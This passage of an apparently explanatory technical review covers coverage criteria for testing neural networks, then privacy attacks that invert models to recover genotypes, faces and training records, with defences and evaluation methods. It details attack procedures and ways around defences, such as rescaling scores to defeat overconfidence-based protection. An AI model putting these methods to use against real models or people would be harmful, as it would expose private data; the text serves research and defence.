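| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | no (correct) | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes (correct) | 2/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes (correct) | 4/4 |

The test inputs reach 100% coverage, and the network's output is correct for all of them. But at x = 3 the neurons output 2, 1, 0 and 0, the score is −1, and the network incorrectly outputs "no". Its output is wrong for every x from 2.5 to 3.5.

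Checking combinations of neurons wouldn't necessarily expose the error, because it depends on how strongly the neurons fire as well as on which ones do. Adding the inputs 1 and 2.2 would cover every combination of active neurons that this network can produce, and its output is correct for both.

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that if one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both activates both neurons. A tester who cares only about coverage then has no reason to try a road with a stop sign and no vehicle. Full coverage can also take little effort. DeepXplore reached it on each MNIST network in under eight seconds from nine seeds, leaving out the fully connected layers, whose neurons are hard to activate.

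### Finer criteria and ways to satisfy them

DeepGauge, a set of criteria published in 2018, takes the strength of each neuron's output into account. *TensorFuzz* (2018) summarises two of them. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs that go above or below a neuron's usual range.

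In the example, suppose the training data ran from 0 to 4, so that h₂ ranged from 0 to 2. With k = 3, the three tests miss the middle section of h₂, from 0.67 to 1.33. Only an x between 2.67 and 3.33 produces a value in that section, and the network is wrong on all of those inputs. Meeting the finer criterion therefore requires a test that triggers the error, although someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong. The choice of k matters a lot, because with k = 1 any test would satisfy the criterion.

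Other criteria measure relations between neurons. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes sign-sign coverage, which is based on modified condition/decision coverage, a strict standard for safety-critical software. Sign-sign coverage checks whether a change in one neuron's sign independently affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

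Surprise adequacy measures how surprising a test input is by how much the network's internal activations for it differ from those for the training examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, explain how to turn this measure into a coverage criterion. The tester sets a lower and an upper limit on surprise, divides the range between them into buckets, and counts the buckets that the test inputs fall into.

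A criterion only measures tests, so the tester also needs a way to generate inputs that satisfy it. One method, concolic testing, combines a concrete run of the program with symbolic reasoning about its formulas. In the example, running x = 2 leaves h₂ at zero. The tool then uses a solver to find an input with x − 2 > 0 and x − 3 ≤ 0, which would activate h₂ but not h₃. The solver might return 3, which exposes the error, or 2.2, which does not. Huang and colleagues report that concolic testing of networks works with neuron coverage and several other criteria.

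Coverage-guided fuzzing does not need a solver. A fuzzer alters inputs, keeps those that increase coverage, and alters them again. TensorFuzz's developers believed it was the first such tool for neural networks. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), it stores the activations that each input produces. To judge whether a new input adds coverage, it checks whether the input's activations lie within a set distance of any stored ones. *DLFuzz* (2018) keeps altered inputs that raise neuron coverage by a certain amount, and *DeepHunter* (2018) uses only alterations meant to preserve the input's meaning. Testers can also use fuzzing to look for inputs that slow the network down instead of inputs it gets wrong.

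Mutation testing evaluates a set of tests by planting a small fault in the program and checking whether any test then gives a different result than it did on the original. The altered program is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one result differs. DeepMutation, published in 2018, applied this to neural networks by planting faults in the training data, the training program or the trained network.

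In the example, changing the weight on h₂ from −3 to −1 produces a mutant that gives the same answers as the original at 0, 2 and 4, so it survives. Only inputs from 2.5 to 3.5 can kill it, and these are the same inputs that the original network gets wrong. The inputs that kill a mutant don't usually match the original's errors this closely. If the planted fault requires retraining, a changed answer doesn't prove that the tests caught the fault, because a retrained network may give slightly different answers by chance.

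### Whether coverage finds faults

DeepGauge found that adding adversarial examples to a test set tends to raise coverage. That doesn't establish whether raising coverage helps testers find more errors, which Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly. They modified PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to also encourage more even activity across a layer's neurons, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or driving video.

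For each network, attack and coverage threshold, researchers calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images on which the attack succeeded. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7), while 33 were negative. Both strongly positive results came from one digit classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The same attack on DenseNet121, a photograph classifier, gave a correlation of −0.83 at the lowest threshold. A tester therefore could not know in advance whether higher coverage would go with more errors or fewer.

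Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, according to two automatic measures of image quality, and it could skew the networks' predictions. One experiment started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images "8", the digit whose images already activated the most neurons.

Each altered image had to both fool the network and spread activity, so some conflict between the two aims was likely. The average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave more weight to spreading activity. The study is therefore good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of tests chosen for other reasons.

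The researchers also found no strong positive correlation between coverage and errors in test suites from two earlier tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the generated driving scenes were completely white but kept their original steering angles, so a "wrong" answer on them did not reveal a real error.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that coverage-guided tools find so many errors because adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the criteria divide up. A search designed to find them would therefore succeed whether or not it raised coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated an earlier critical study, and its results support this explanation. Gradient attacks exposed more failures than coverage-guided methods, and inputs that raised coverage were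 no better for retraining.

### Replies and recent replications

Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and fault-finding are different. A test suite of only edge cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary inputs untested, just as a single test that exposes a bug in ordinary software may run very little of the code. They also object that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, when developers also worry about programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings. I think this is a fair objection to using attack success as the only measure. But low code coverage is a useful warning because an untested line can hide a bug. It is less clear what an inactive neuron hides, since some neurons, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars.

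Another reply is to design a better criterion. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is distribution-aware: it measures how the outputs of a whole layer spread out and vary together, without thresholds. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC = (1/m²) · (sum of the absolute values of all entries in the layer's covariance matrix)

and the network's total is the sum over its layers. The covariance matrix contains each neuron's variance and a measure of how each pair of neurons varies together. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed earlier criteria.

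Kim and colleagues show that extra tests can lower this variance-based score, which violates a basic property of coverage. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, and 100 if they come last, because the method ignores them.

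The effect also appears in real networks. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the other layers had little effect on the score. Kim and another of the critics, Shin Yoo, had helped to devise surprise adequacy, a rival criterion, but anyone can check the simple arithmetic behind the objection about order.

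In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria, including NLC, on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either adversarial versions, which changed the model's answer, or versions with similar small edits that did not change it. Comparing the two separates the effect of errors from the effect of having more inputs.

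Adding harmless edits raised coverage by nearly as much as adding adversarial ones. On BERT-type models, for example, harmless edits raised neuron boundary coverage by 0.193 and adversarial edits raised it by 0.198. Ren and colleagues report that erroneous inputs had an average advantage of 0.32%. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but the effect is too small to be of much use in telling whether a test suite contains errors. Using coverage to guide the search produced only slightly more adversarial inputs. The paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

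The coverage criteria did better at measuring variety. In 44 of 56 cases, they ranked a set of different texts above sets made by repeatedly editing a few of them. This test follows a design by Yuan and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues dispute because near-copies can still produce varied activations in the network. When Kim and colleagues made noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the network's activations were distributed almost as they were on the full test set. Copies of 100 similar images gave a very different distribution. Coverage may therefore help a tester notice that a test set is too narrow, but gradient attacks are still better for finding errors.

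### Data leakage

No published coverage criterion appears to target leakage of training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers from 2017 to 2025 and lists robustness and fairness as testing aims, but not privacy. The gap is understandable, because a privacy audit has to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, and an input can activate every neuron without revealing that.

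Two recent methods resemble coverage testing in technique or in name. *LeakBoost* (2026) is a membership inference attack that alters an input so that the network's internal activations show more clearly whether the original was in the training data. It uses white-box access much as DeepXplore does, but it does not measure how much of the network has been exercised. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) also concerns leakage, but its "coverage" refers to overlapping word sequences in texts rather than to neurons.

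## What model inversion recovers and how it works

Researchers have used "model inversion" to describe attacks that recover a missing fact about a person, a typical member of a class, or an actual training record. A method that produces one of these may be useless for the others, and each result exposes people to a different harm.

### A missing attribute, a likeness or a record

The name comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers had fitted a linear model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, ran this model backwards. Their attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some background details, and wants to know the patient's gene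 variant:

1. Complete the patient's record with each possible variant in turn. If other details are missing too, try every combination.
2. Run the model on each completed record and compare the predicted dose with the real one.
3. Weight each record by how likely an error of that size is, multiplied by how common its values are in the population.
4. Add up the weights for each variant and choose the variant with the largest total.

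Suppose the VKORC1 variants G/G, A/G and A/A occur in 40%, 35% and 25% of patients. For otherwise identical patients with these variants, the model predicts weekly doses of 42, 32 and 22 milligrams, respectively. Without the model, the attacker's best guess is G/G, which is right 40% of the time. If the target patient takes 30 milligrams a week and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 milligrams, the weights for G/G, A/G and A/A are 0.130, 0.339 and 0.152, so the best guess becomes A/G, with a probability of about 55%.

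On the 2,644 patients in the real training data, the attack predicted VKORC1 up to 22 points more accurately than always guessing the most common variant, which is right 36% of the time. A model trained directly to predict the gene was only about 5 points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a model trained to predict that gene beat the 75% accuracy of guessing. The attack relies on a correlation between the attribute and the model's output, and a linear model found almost none for CYP2C9.

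Trying every value is impossible for a photograph, which has thousands of unknown pixels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) instead describes a search for an image that a face recogniser would confidently assign to a given name. Paid online workers saw each result alongside five photographs and were asked which one matched, if any. For the simplest of three recognisers, they answered correctly 75% of the time, while random guessing would have scored under 20%. The five photographs were not in the training set, so the attack had recovered a likeness of the person rather than a copy of one picture.

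Recovering an actual training record is even harder. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use "data reconstruction" only for attacks that aim to recover the training dataset itself, and note that some researchers argue that producing one representative image per class should not count.

### Attacks that resemble inversion

Several other privacy attacks overlap with inversion in method or in name. They differ in what the attacker starts with and what the attacker learns:

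| Attack | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The model and part of a person's record | The missing part |
| Class inversion | The model and a label | A typical member of the class |
| Record reconstruction | The model | Actual training records |
| Membership inference | The model and a complete record | Whether the record was in the training set |
| Gradient inversion | An update sent during shared training | The records used to compute the update |
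| Text extraction | A language model | Passages from its training text |

Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could reconstruct records by testing every possible one. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is too many to test.

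Gradient inversion recovers participants' data in federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. Suppose the first layer of a network computes h = w·x + b, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to h. The gradient for w is then g·x and the gradient for b is g, so dividing the first by the second gives the input x exactly. This works for one record at a time. For larger batches, the Deep Leakage attack starts with a made-up input and label and adjusts them until their gradient matches the one the participant sent.

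Later versions also use prior knowledge of what real images look like. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) points out that some of this knowledge may be unavailable in practice, since one method needs a type of layer that many shared models lack and others need public data similar to the private data. An attacker who has only the finished model cannot use any of these methods, because they all need gradients from training.

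Because a language model generates text, an attacker can extract training data by prompting it and looking for passages that repeat the data word for word. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that extraction also works on diffusion models, which generate images. A classifier outputs only scores, so an attacker has to search for an image that produces the right ones.

"Inversion" can also mean recovering an input from the numbers a model uses to represent it. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes an attack in which a second network learns to turn a model's representation of a DNA sequence back into the sequence. The victim is whoever supplied the sequence, even if the model was never trained on it. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a finished model from leaks that someone plants during training, for instance through a compromised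 open-source component.

### Whether a typical face breaches anyone's privacy

If an attack returns only an average member of a class, or an inference that any good statistical model would support, it may seem that nobody's secret has leaked. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inverting a model yields a typical member of a class or an inference from a general pattern, never a training record.
2. Any accurate model of the same population would yield the same result, whether or not a particular person's data went into it.
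3. A model breaches a person's privacy only if it reveals more about them because it used their data.
4. Therefore, inversion breaches nobody's privacy.

Most model inversion attacks recover a typical input for a class, not a particular training example. How well this protects privacy depends on how many people share the class. A typical chest X-ray for "pneumonia" shows no particular patient, but inverting a face recogniser with one class per employee can reveal a likeness of each employee.

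The warfarin study mostly supports premise 2. The attack improved accuracy on VKORC1 by up to 22 points in total, and it was 3 points more accurate for patients in the training set than for patients outside it. Most of the gain came from a biological link between genes and dose, so the attack would also expose patients who had never contributed data.

The 2015 study also attacked decision trees fitted to survey answers, where premise 2 fails. One tree came from a survey that asked whether respondents had cheated on a partner. The service that hosted the trees published how many training cases followed each path through a tree. With these counts, the attack identified 21.1% of the respondents who had admitted cheating, and it never wrongly identified anyone in the training set as a cheater. Its precision was much worse for people outside the training set, so taking part in the survey had put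 respondents at greater risk. An auditor can test premise 2 by comparing an attack's accuracy on people inside and outside the training set.

The premise also fails for the face recogniser. If the developer had never used an employee's photographs, the network would have no class for that employee, so an attacker would have nothing to invert.

Premise 3 resembles the standard behind differential privacy, and whether there is a breach under it depends on what counts as one person's data. No single photograph causes a breach, because removing one of an employee's seven photographs would barely change the likeness, but removing all seven would eliminate it. The employee presumably cares about their face rather than any one picture of it, so it is sensible to treat the whole set as the unit.

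One could also reject premise 3, because a patient loses a secret when an insurer works out their genes from their dose, regardless of whose data trained the model. But by this standard, every published finding that links genes to doses breaches patients' privacy. Deleting a patient's record from the training set would also do little to protect them. Protection would require keeping either the model or the dose from the attacker, and Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access where privacy and usefulness conflict.

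The objection therefore holds for classes that contain many people and for most of what the warfarin model revealed, but not for likenesses of individuals or for the decision trees trained on survey data.

### Optimising pixels

The 2015 face attack treats every pixel as an unknown and uses gradient descent to minimise

c(x) = 1 − (the network's confidence that x shows the target person) + (a term for anything else the attacker knows)

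The search starts from an image of zeros and runs for up to 5,000 steps. It resembles a targeted adversarial attack, but it doesn't have to stay close to an original image. The recognisers were trained on small greyscale photographs of 40 people, with seven photographs per person. An attack took 1.4 seconds on a recogniser with no hidden layers, about 22 minutes on one with a single hidden layer, and about 12 minutes on one with two. The faces recovered from the more complex networks were blurrier.

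The method failed on deeper networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep face recognisers, and it produced meaningless patterns. The networks still assigned these patterns to the right people, so the search had found adversarial examples instead of faces. A high score from the target model is therefore weak evidence that an attack has recovered anything.

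One remedy is to penalise images that don't look natural. Wen and colleagues describe two such methods, both originally built for other purposes. DeepDream penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. DeepInversion also searches for images that reproduce the averages some networks store in their batch-normalisation layers during training.

### Searching a generator's latent space

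Generative Model Inversion (GMI), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, restricts the search to images that look like faces. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of other people. The GAN's generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image, and its discriminator D scores how real an image looks. Training also rewards the generator for producing faces that produce different responses in the target model, so that the model's scores can guide the later search.

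The attacker then keeps both parts fixed and searches over z instead of over pixels, minimising

L_prior(z) + λ · L_id(z), where L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)) and L_id(z) = −log C(G(z))

Here C(G(z)) is the probability that the target model assigns to the target person. The prior loss penalises images that look fake, and the identity loss penalises images that look like someone else. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100, so raising the target's probability from 1% to 90%, which lowers the identity loss from 4.6 to 0.1, reduces the total loss by about 450. They ran the search from five random starting points for 1,500 steps each and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

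They measured success with an evaluation model, a second classifier that identifies the person in an image. It recognised the right person out of 1,000 in 28%, 44% and 46% of the reconstructions from the three recognisers. Optimising pixels scored 0% on all three, as did using a generator without the target model, so the identities came from the target model rather than the public photographs. The next section discusses problems with this measure of success.

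An attacker who already has part of a photograph can do better. When Zhang and colleagues covered the middle of each face, the attack's reconstructions scored between 78% and 82%, compared with 34% for a generator used alone. The type of public data mattered more than the amount. Cutting the number of people in the public set from 1,000 to 100 lowered the score by at most 7 points. Using a different collection, with more sunglasses in it, lowered the score by more than 20 points, though aligning and cropping those photographs recovered much of the loss.

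### KEDMI, PLGMI and Plug and Play Attacks

GMI makes little use of the target model when training the generator. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) introduced KEDMI, which uses it more. The attacker runs the public photographs through the target model and records the probability it gives to each of its K people. The discriminator then learns to predict these probabilities as well as to spot fakes, which pushes the generator towards the features that the target model relies on.

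KEDMI also searches for a range of images instead of one, because a person's training photographs vary in pose and expression. It represents the latent vector as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and adjusts μ and σ until typical samples look real and score highly for the target.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, noted that the generator still mixed everyone together. Their attack, PLGMI, first groups the public photographs by picking, for each target person, those that the target model scores highest for that person. If the target is a young man with blond hair, most of the chosen faces will have blond hair too. The generator learns each group separately, so the later search covers only faces roughly similar to the target's.

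PLGMI also changes the identity loss to the highest score among the other people minus the target's score, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Its gradient with respect to the target's score is −1, whatever the target's probability p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that gradient is p − 1, which is only −0.01 at p = 0.99, so the search slows down long before the face is right.

Yuan and colleagues compared the three methods on a VGG16 face recogniser trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The figures show how often the evaluation model recognised the right person:

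| Source of the public photographs | GMI | KEDMI | PLGMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people in CelebA | 21% | 63% | 97% |
| FFHQ | 11% | 34% | 89% |
| FaceScrub | 2% | 5% | 55% |

All three methods did worse when the public photographs came from a different collection, but PLGMI lost much less than the others on FFHQ.

KEDMI and PLGMI need a new generator for each target model. Plug and Play Attacks (PPA), which Struppek and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a ready-made generator called StyleGAN that produces high-resolution faces. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes PPA in three stages. PPA first samples many random faces and keeps those that the target model scores highest for the target person. It then improves them by gradient descent while applying random transformations to each image. Finally, it keeps the faces whose scores stay high under further transformations,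 which helps to remove images that merely trick the model.

PPA's identity loss uses Poincaré distance, which is measured in a curved space. Like PLGMI's loss, it keeps the gradient from vanishing when the model is nearly certain. A later attack, PPDG, builds on PPA by using "pseudo-private" data to adapt the generator to the target.

According to the summary in *Beyond Homophily* (2026), Variational Model Inversion changes the search by treating inversion as estimating a probability distribution, which gives more varied results.

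### Attacks without the weights

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues also tried their face attack without access to the model's weights, estimating the gradient from confidence scores with two queries per pixel. Each image had 10,304 pixels, so one gradient took about 20,600 queries. At 70 milliseconds per query, each gradient would take 24 minutes and an attack of 3,100 steps about 52 days. The method was practical only for the recogniser with no hidden layers, where an attack finished in about a minute.

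Yang and colleagues avoided the search by training a second network, a decoder, to turn the target model's scores back into images. The attacker sends public images to the target model, records the scores it returns, and trains the decoder on these pairs. The attacker can then give the decoder scores that strongly favour one class.

Kahla and colleagues showed in 2022 that inversion is possible even when a service returns only a label. Their attack makes small changes to a generated image and records which ones alter the label. These changes show where the edge of the target's region lies, so the attack can move away from it towards images whose label is less easily changed. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) instead trains a diffusion model to generate images for a given label, using the labels that the attacked model assigns.

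*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, concludes that reconstruction quality depends on how much the interface exposes and how strong the attacker's generative model is.

### Recovering real training points

Haim and colleagues showed in 2022 that some networks contain enough information in their weights to recover actual training records, without any public data. Their attack uses a mathematical result about how training ends. For a network f with parameters θ and training records x₁, x₂ and so on, labelled +1 or −1, it says that

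θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇f(x₂) + …

up to an overall scale. Each ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, and each λ is a number that is zero or more. In other words, the finished parameters are a weighted sum of contributions from the training records.

A linear classifier f(x) = w·x shows how a model's weights can expose its training data. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so if it trains on the single record (2, 1) with label +1, its weights end up proportional to that record. With many records, the weights are a mixture of them all, and a linear classifier has too few weights to separate them. A deep network may have enough, since a million weights provide a million equations, while 100 small colour photographs of 3,072 values each contain about 307,000 unknowns. The attack starts with random guesses for the records and their coefficients, the λs, and adjusts them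 until the weighted sum of gradients matches the network's real parameters.

The equation holds only under strict assumptions:

- The network has two classes and uses ReLUs.
- It is homogeneous, so that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. Many common designs break this rule.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues long enough to approach its limit.

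Even then, λ is zero for any record that the network classifies correctly by more than the minimum margin. Such a record contributes nothing to the equation, so the attack may recover only part of the training set.

### Predictive power and invertibility

Zhang and colleagues also proved in 2019 that, in a certain sense, a model that predicts better is easier to invert. They split each input into a sensitive part s and the remaining part r, and write p_f(y | s, r) for the probability that model f gives to label y. The predictive power of the sensitive part is how much it helps the model to predict the label:

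U_f(r, y) = the average of [ log p_f(y | s, r) − log p_f(y | r) ]

The average runs over the values of s that people with label y and other details r really have. An ideal attacker combines the model with prior knowledge through Bayes' rule:

p_f(s | y, r) = p_f(y | s, r) · p(s | r) / p_f(y | r)

The theorem is that if U is at least as high for one model as for another, for every label, then the first model gives the attacker an estimate of s at least as close to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The proof substitutes Bayes' rule into the divergence, which gives a term that doesn't depend on the model, minus U_f, so a higher U_f means a smaller divergence.

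Suppose half the population carries a gene, and 90% of people with label y carry it. One model gives label y a probability of 0.9 for carriers and 0.1 for everyone else, so its U is 0.37. An attacker who uses this model and knows that someone has label y correctly infers a 90% chance that the person carries the gene. A second model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so its U is only 0.14. An attacker who uses it infers a 60% chance, and the divergence is 0.23, compared with zero for the first model.

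The result assumes that the attacker already knows p(s | r), for example from public data, and can compute the whole distribution of s. Nobody can compute that distribution for photographs, so real attacks search for one good image and may fail to find it. The theorem also does not cover pairs of models where each is better on some labels, and U is not the same as accuracy on a test set. In the experiments, the attack generally worked better on networks with higher predictive power, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by removing the sensitive part of the image and measuring the drop in accuracy.

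Yeom and colleagues had earlier found, in theory, that a model is easier to invert the more it overfits its training data. This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which links easier inversion to better prediction, even though overfitting makes a model predict less well, because the two results concern different attackers. Yeom and colleagues' attacker already knows the population's statistics and wants facts about the people in one training set, while the attacker in the 2019 theorem wants to learn the statistics.

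### How the defences work

Most defences change how the developer trains the network. Four have become standard points of comparison:

- **MID** adds a penalty for mutual information, a measure of how much the network's internal values reveal about the input.
- **BiDO** penalises dependence between the input and the network's internal values, but rewards dependence between those values and the label. The aim is to keep only what the task needs.
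- **Transfer learning (TL-DMI)** starts with a network trained on other data and uses the private data to adjust only some of its weights.
- **Negative label smoothing (NegLS)** trains towards targets beyond complete certainty. With ten classes and a smoothing value of −0.05, the target is 1.045 for the right class and −0.005 for each of the others.

Researchers usually test these defences with standard PPA. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made two changes to the attack. They raised its initial step size tenfold and replaced its Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, either plain or with negative smoothing. Negative smoothing, the idea behind the NegLS defence, also improves the attack because the gradient doesn't vanish when the model is completely certain. In the ten-class example, the gradient with respect to the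 target's score is p − 1.045, which is −0.045 when p = 1.

The table shows how often the evaluation model recognised the right person in attacks on a ResNet-152 network trained on FaceScrub. MIDRE, a 2025 defence, erases random parts of the training images. Trap-MID, a 2024 defence, is designed to mislead the attack's search.

| Defence | Standard PPA | Strongest version tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
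| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Every defence still helps, but much of the apparent protection came from weaknesses in the standard attack. The network with MID was slightly more accurate on ordinary test images than the undefended one, at 95.0% compared with 94.3%. This is consistent with the predictive-power theorem, which concerns an ideal attacker and does not measure predictive power by test accuracy.

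### Why the defences work

The defences MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are based on the idea that a network leaks less of its training data if it stores less information about it. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this idea in three ways in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

Researchers measured how strongly the networks' internal values depended on the training images, using the same measure as BiDO. The defended networks scored about the same as an undefended one in most layers. When the researchers changed BiDO's settings so that the measure fell in most layers, the attack succeeded slightly more often, in 81.5% of cases instead of 78.0%.

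They then shuffled the training labels, so no pattern linked the faces to the names and the network had to memorise every image. PPA failed on this network, but each class now contained a random mixture of people, so there was no typical face to find. The result shows that memorising images doesn't make a network vulnerable to class inversion, but not that the memorised images are safe from attacks that look for individual records.

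When a network was trained on images with 97.8% of their pixels deleted, PPA still produced faces that the evaluation model recognised 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images. The remaining pixels were enough for the network to tell people apart, and the generator could fill in the rest from the general patterns of faces it had learned. Some of the detail in a reconstruction may therefore never have been in the network's training data.

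Torp and colleagues argue that the defences work by making networks rely on non-robust features, which help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they built a defence, anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), that encourages such features directly. It alters an image slightly so that the network classifies it as another person, then trains the network to give that wrong answer. AT-AT cut the success of standard PPA from 84% to 6.5%, but made the network easier to fool with adversarial examples.

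In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues offer a further explanation of how the defences BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS hinder inversion. Inversion starts from faces of people who were not in the network's training data. For such faces, an undefended network's average confidence in its best match was 0.42. The average rose to 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with NegLS. The attack therefore soon finds a face that the network classifies as the target with high confidence, and stops improving even though the face looks nothing like the target. The same overconfidence could make a face-recognition door system admit a stranger.

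To check this, they divided a defended network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which lowers the network's confidence without changing any predicted label. Raising the constant from 4 to 35 increased the attack's success rate from 29% to 84%. Anyone with the weights could make this change, so the experiment also suggests a way to get around the defence.

Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, a standard training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. A training image might be 70% one person and 30% another, with its label split in the same proportions. On FaceScrub, Mixup cut PPA's success rate from 85.93% to 10.93% without making the network overconfident about strangers. But a month earlier, Smith and colleagues had tested Mixup on CelebA, where their adapted attacks raised the success rate against it from 25.6% to 66.8%, close to the 69.5% they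 reached on an undefended network. Mixup might resist adapted attacks better on FaceScrub, but standard PPA's low success rate there is not enough to show that.

Other defences limit what a service reveals, without changing how the network is trained. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the confidence scores could greatly weaken their face attack, though they did not try adapting the attack to the rounding. *Robust Privacy* (2026) applies the idea of a certificate to the same problem by making the released prediction constant throughout a neighbourhood of each input, so an attacker learns nothing from small changes to a query. An attacker who has the weights can avoid both defences by running the network directly.

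## Measuring and bounding what inversion leaks

The success rates in the previous section depend on judging whether a reconstructed face shows the right person. Checking tens of thousands of images by eye is slow, so researchers usually use an evaluation model trained on the same private photographs as the target model.

Zhang and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 with their GMI attack. They evaluated the attack with a separate network, because meaningless patterns can fool the target model. The evaluation network was 96% accurate on the people in the private data.

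They also reported distances. Feature distance compares the evaluation model's internal values for a reconstruction with the average for the target's class, so it misses differences that the model doesn't detect. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares pixels, so it penalises a recognisable face that has only shifted or turned. Later studies added the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall distribution of reconstructed images with that of the training images.

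### Reconstructions that fool both networks

The evaluation model can be badly wrong. Wen and colleagues show images that look like random noise but that an evaluation model assigned to the target class with confidence above 0.9.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, trace such errors to Type I adversarial examples. If x′ is such an example, made from an original x, then

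network's label for x′ = network's label for x, but right label for x′ ≠ right label for x

In inversion, x is a real photograph of the target person and x′ is the reconstruction. The attack searches for an x′ that the target model labels as that person. Any failed reconstruction that the model accepts, such as a face that belongs to nobody in particular, is a Type I example by definition, because the model gives x and x′ the same label even though they don't show the same person.

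Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same task, and the standard test uses two such networks. A second network may therefore accept the image too, though the definition does not guarantee this.

Ho and colleagues ran Plug and Play Attacks (PPA) on a ResNet18 network trained on FaceScrub and kept only the reconstructions that did not show the target. The evaluation model still assigned 89.04% of them to the target. As a control, the researchers gave random FaceScrub names to the same number of ordinary photographs of people outside FaceScrub. The evaluation model's predictions matched 0.94% of those names. For the PLGMI attack on a network trained on CelebA, the figures were 97.55% and zero.

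This control is too easy, so it can't show how much of the gap is adversarial. FaceScrub has 530 people, so a random face rarely resembles the person whose name it is given, whereas the attack selects faces that the target model scores as similar to the target person. Some failures may resemble that person so closely that even a sound face recogniser would accept them. Photographs of lookalikes would have made a better comparison. Whatever the cause, the evaluation model accepts most of the images it ought to reject.

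### Scoring the attacks again

Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that can read images. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and used it to judge whether they show the same person. They re-assessed 27 attack set-ups this way, 23 against undefended networks and four against defended ones.
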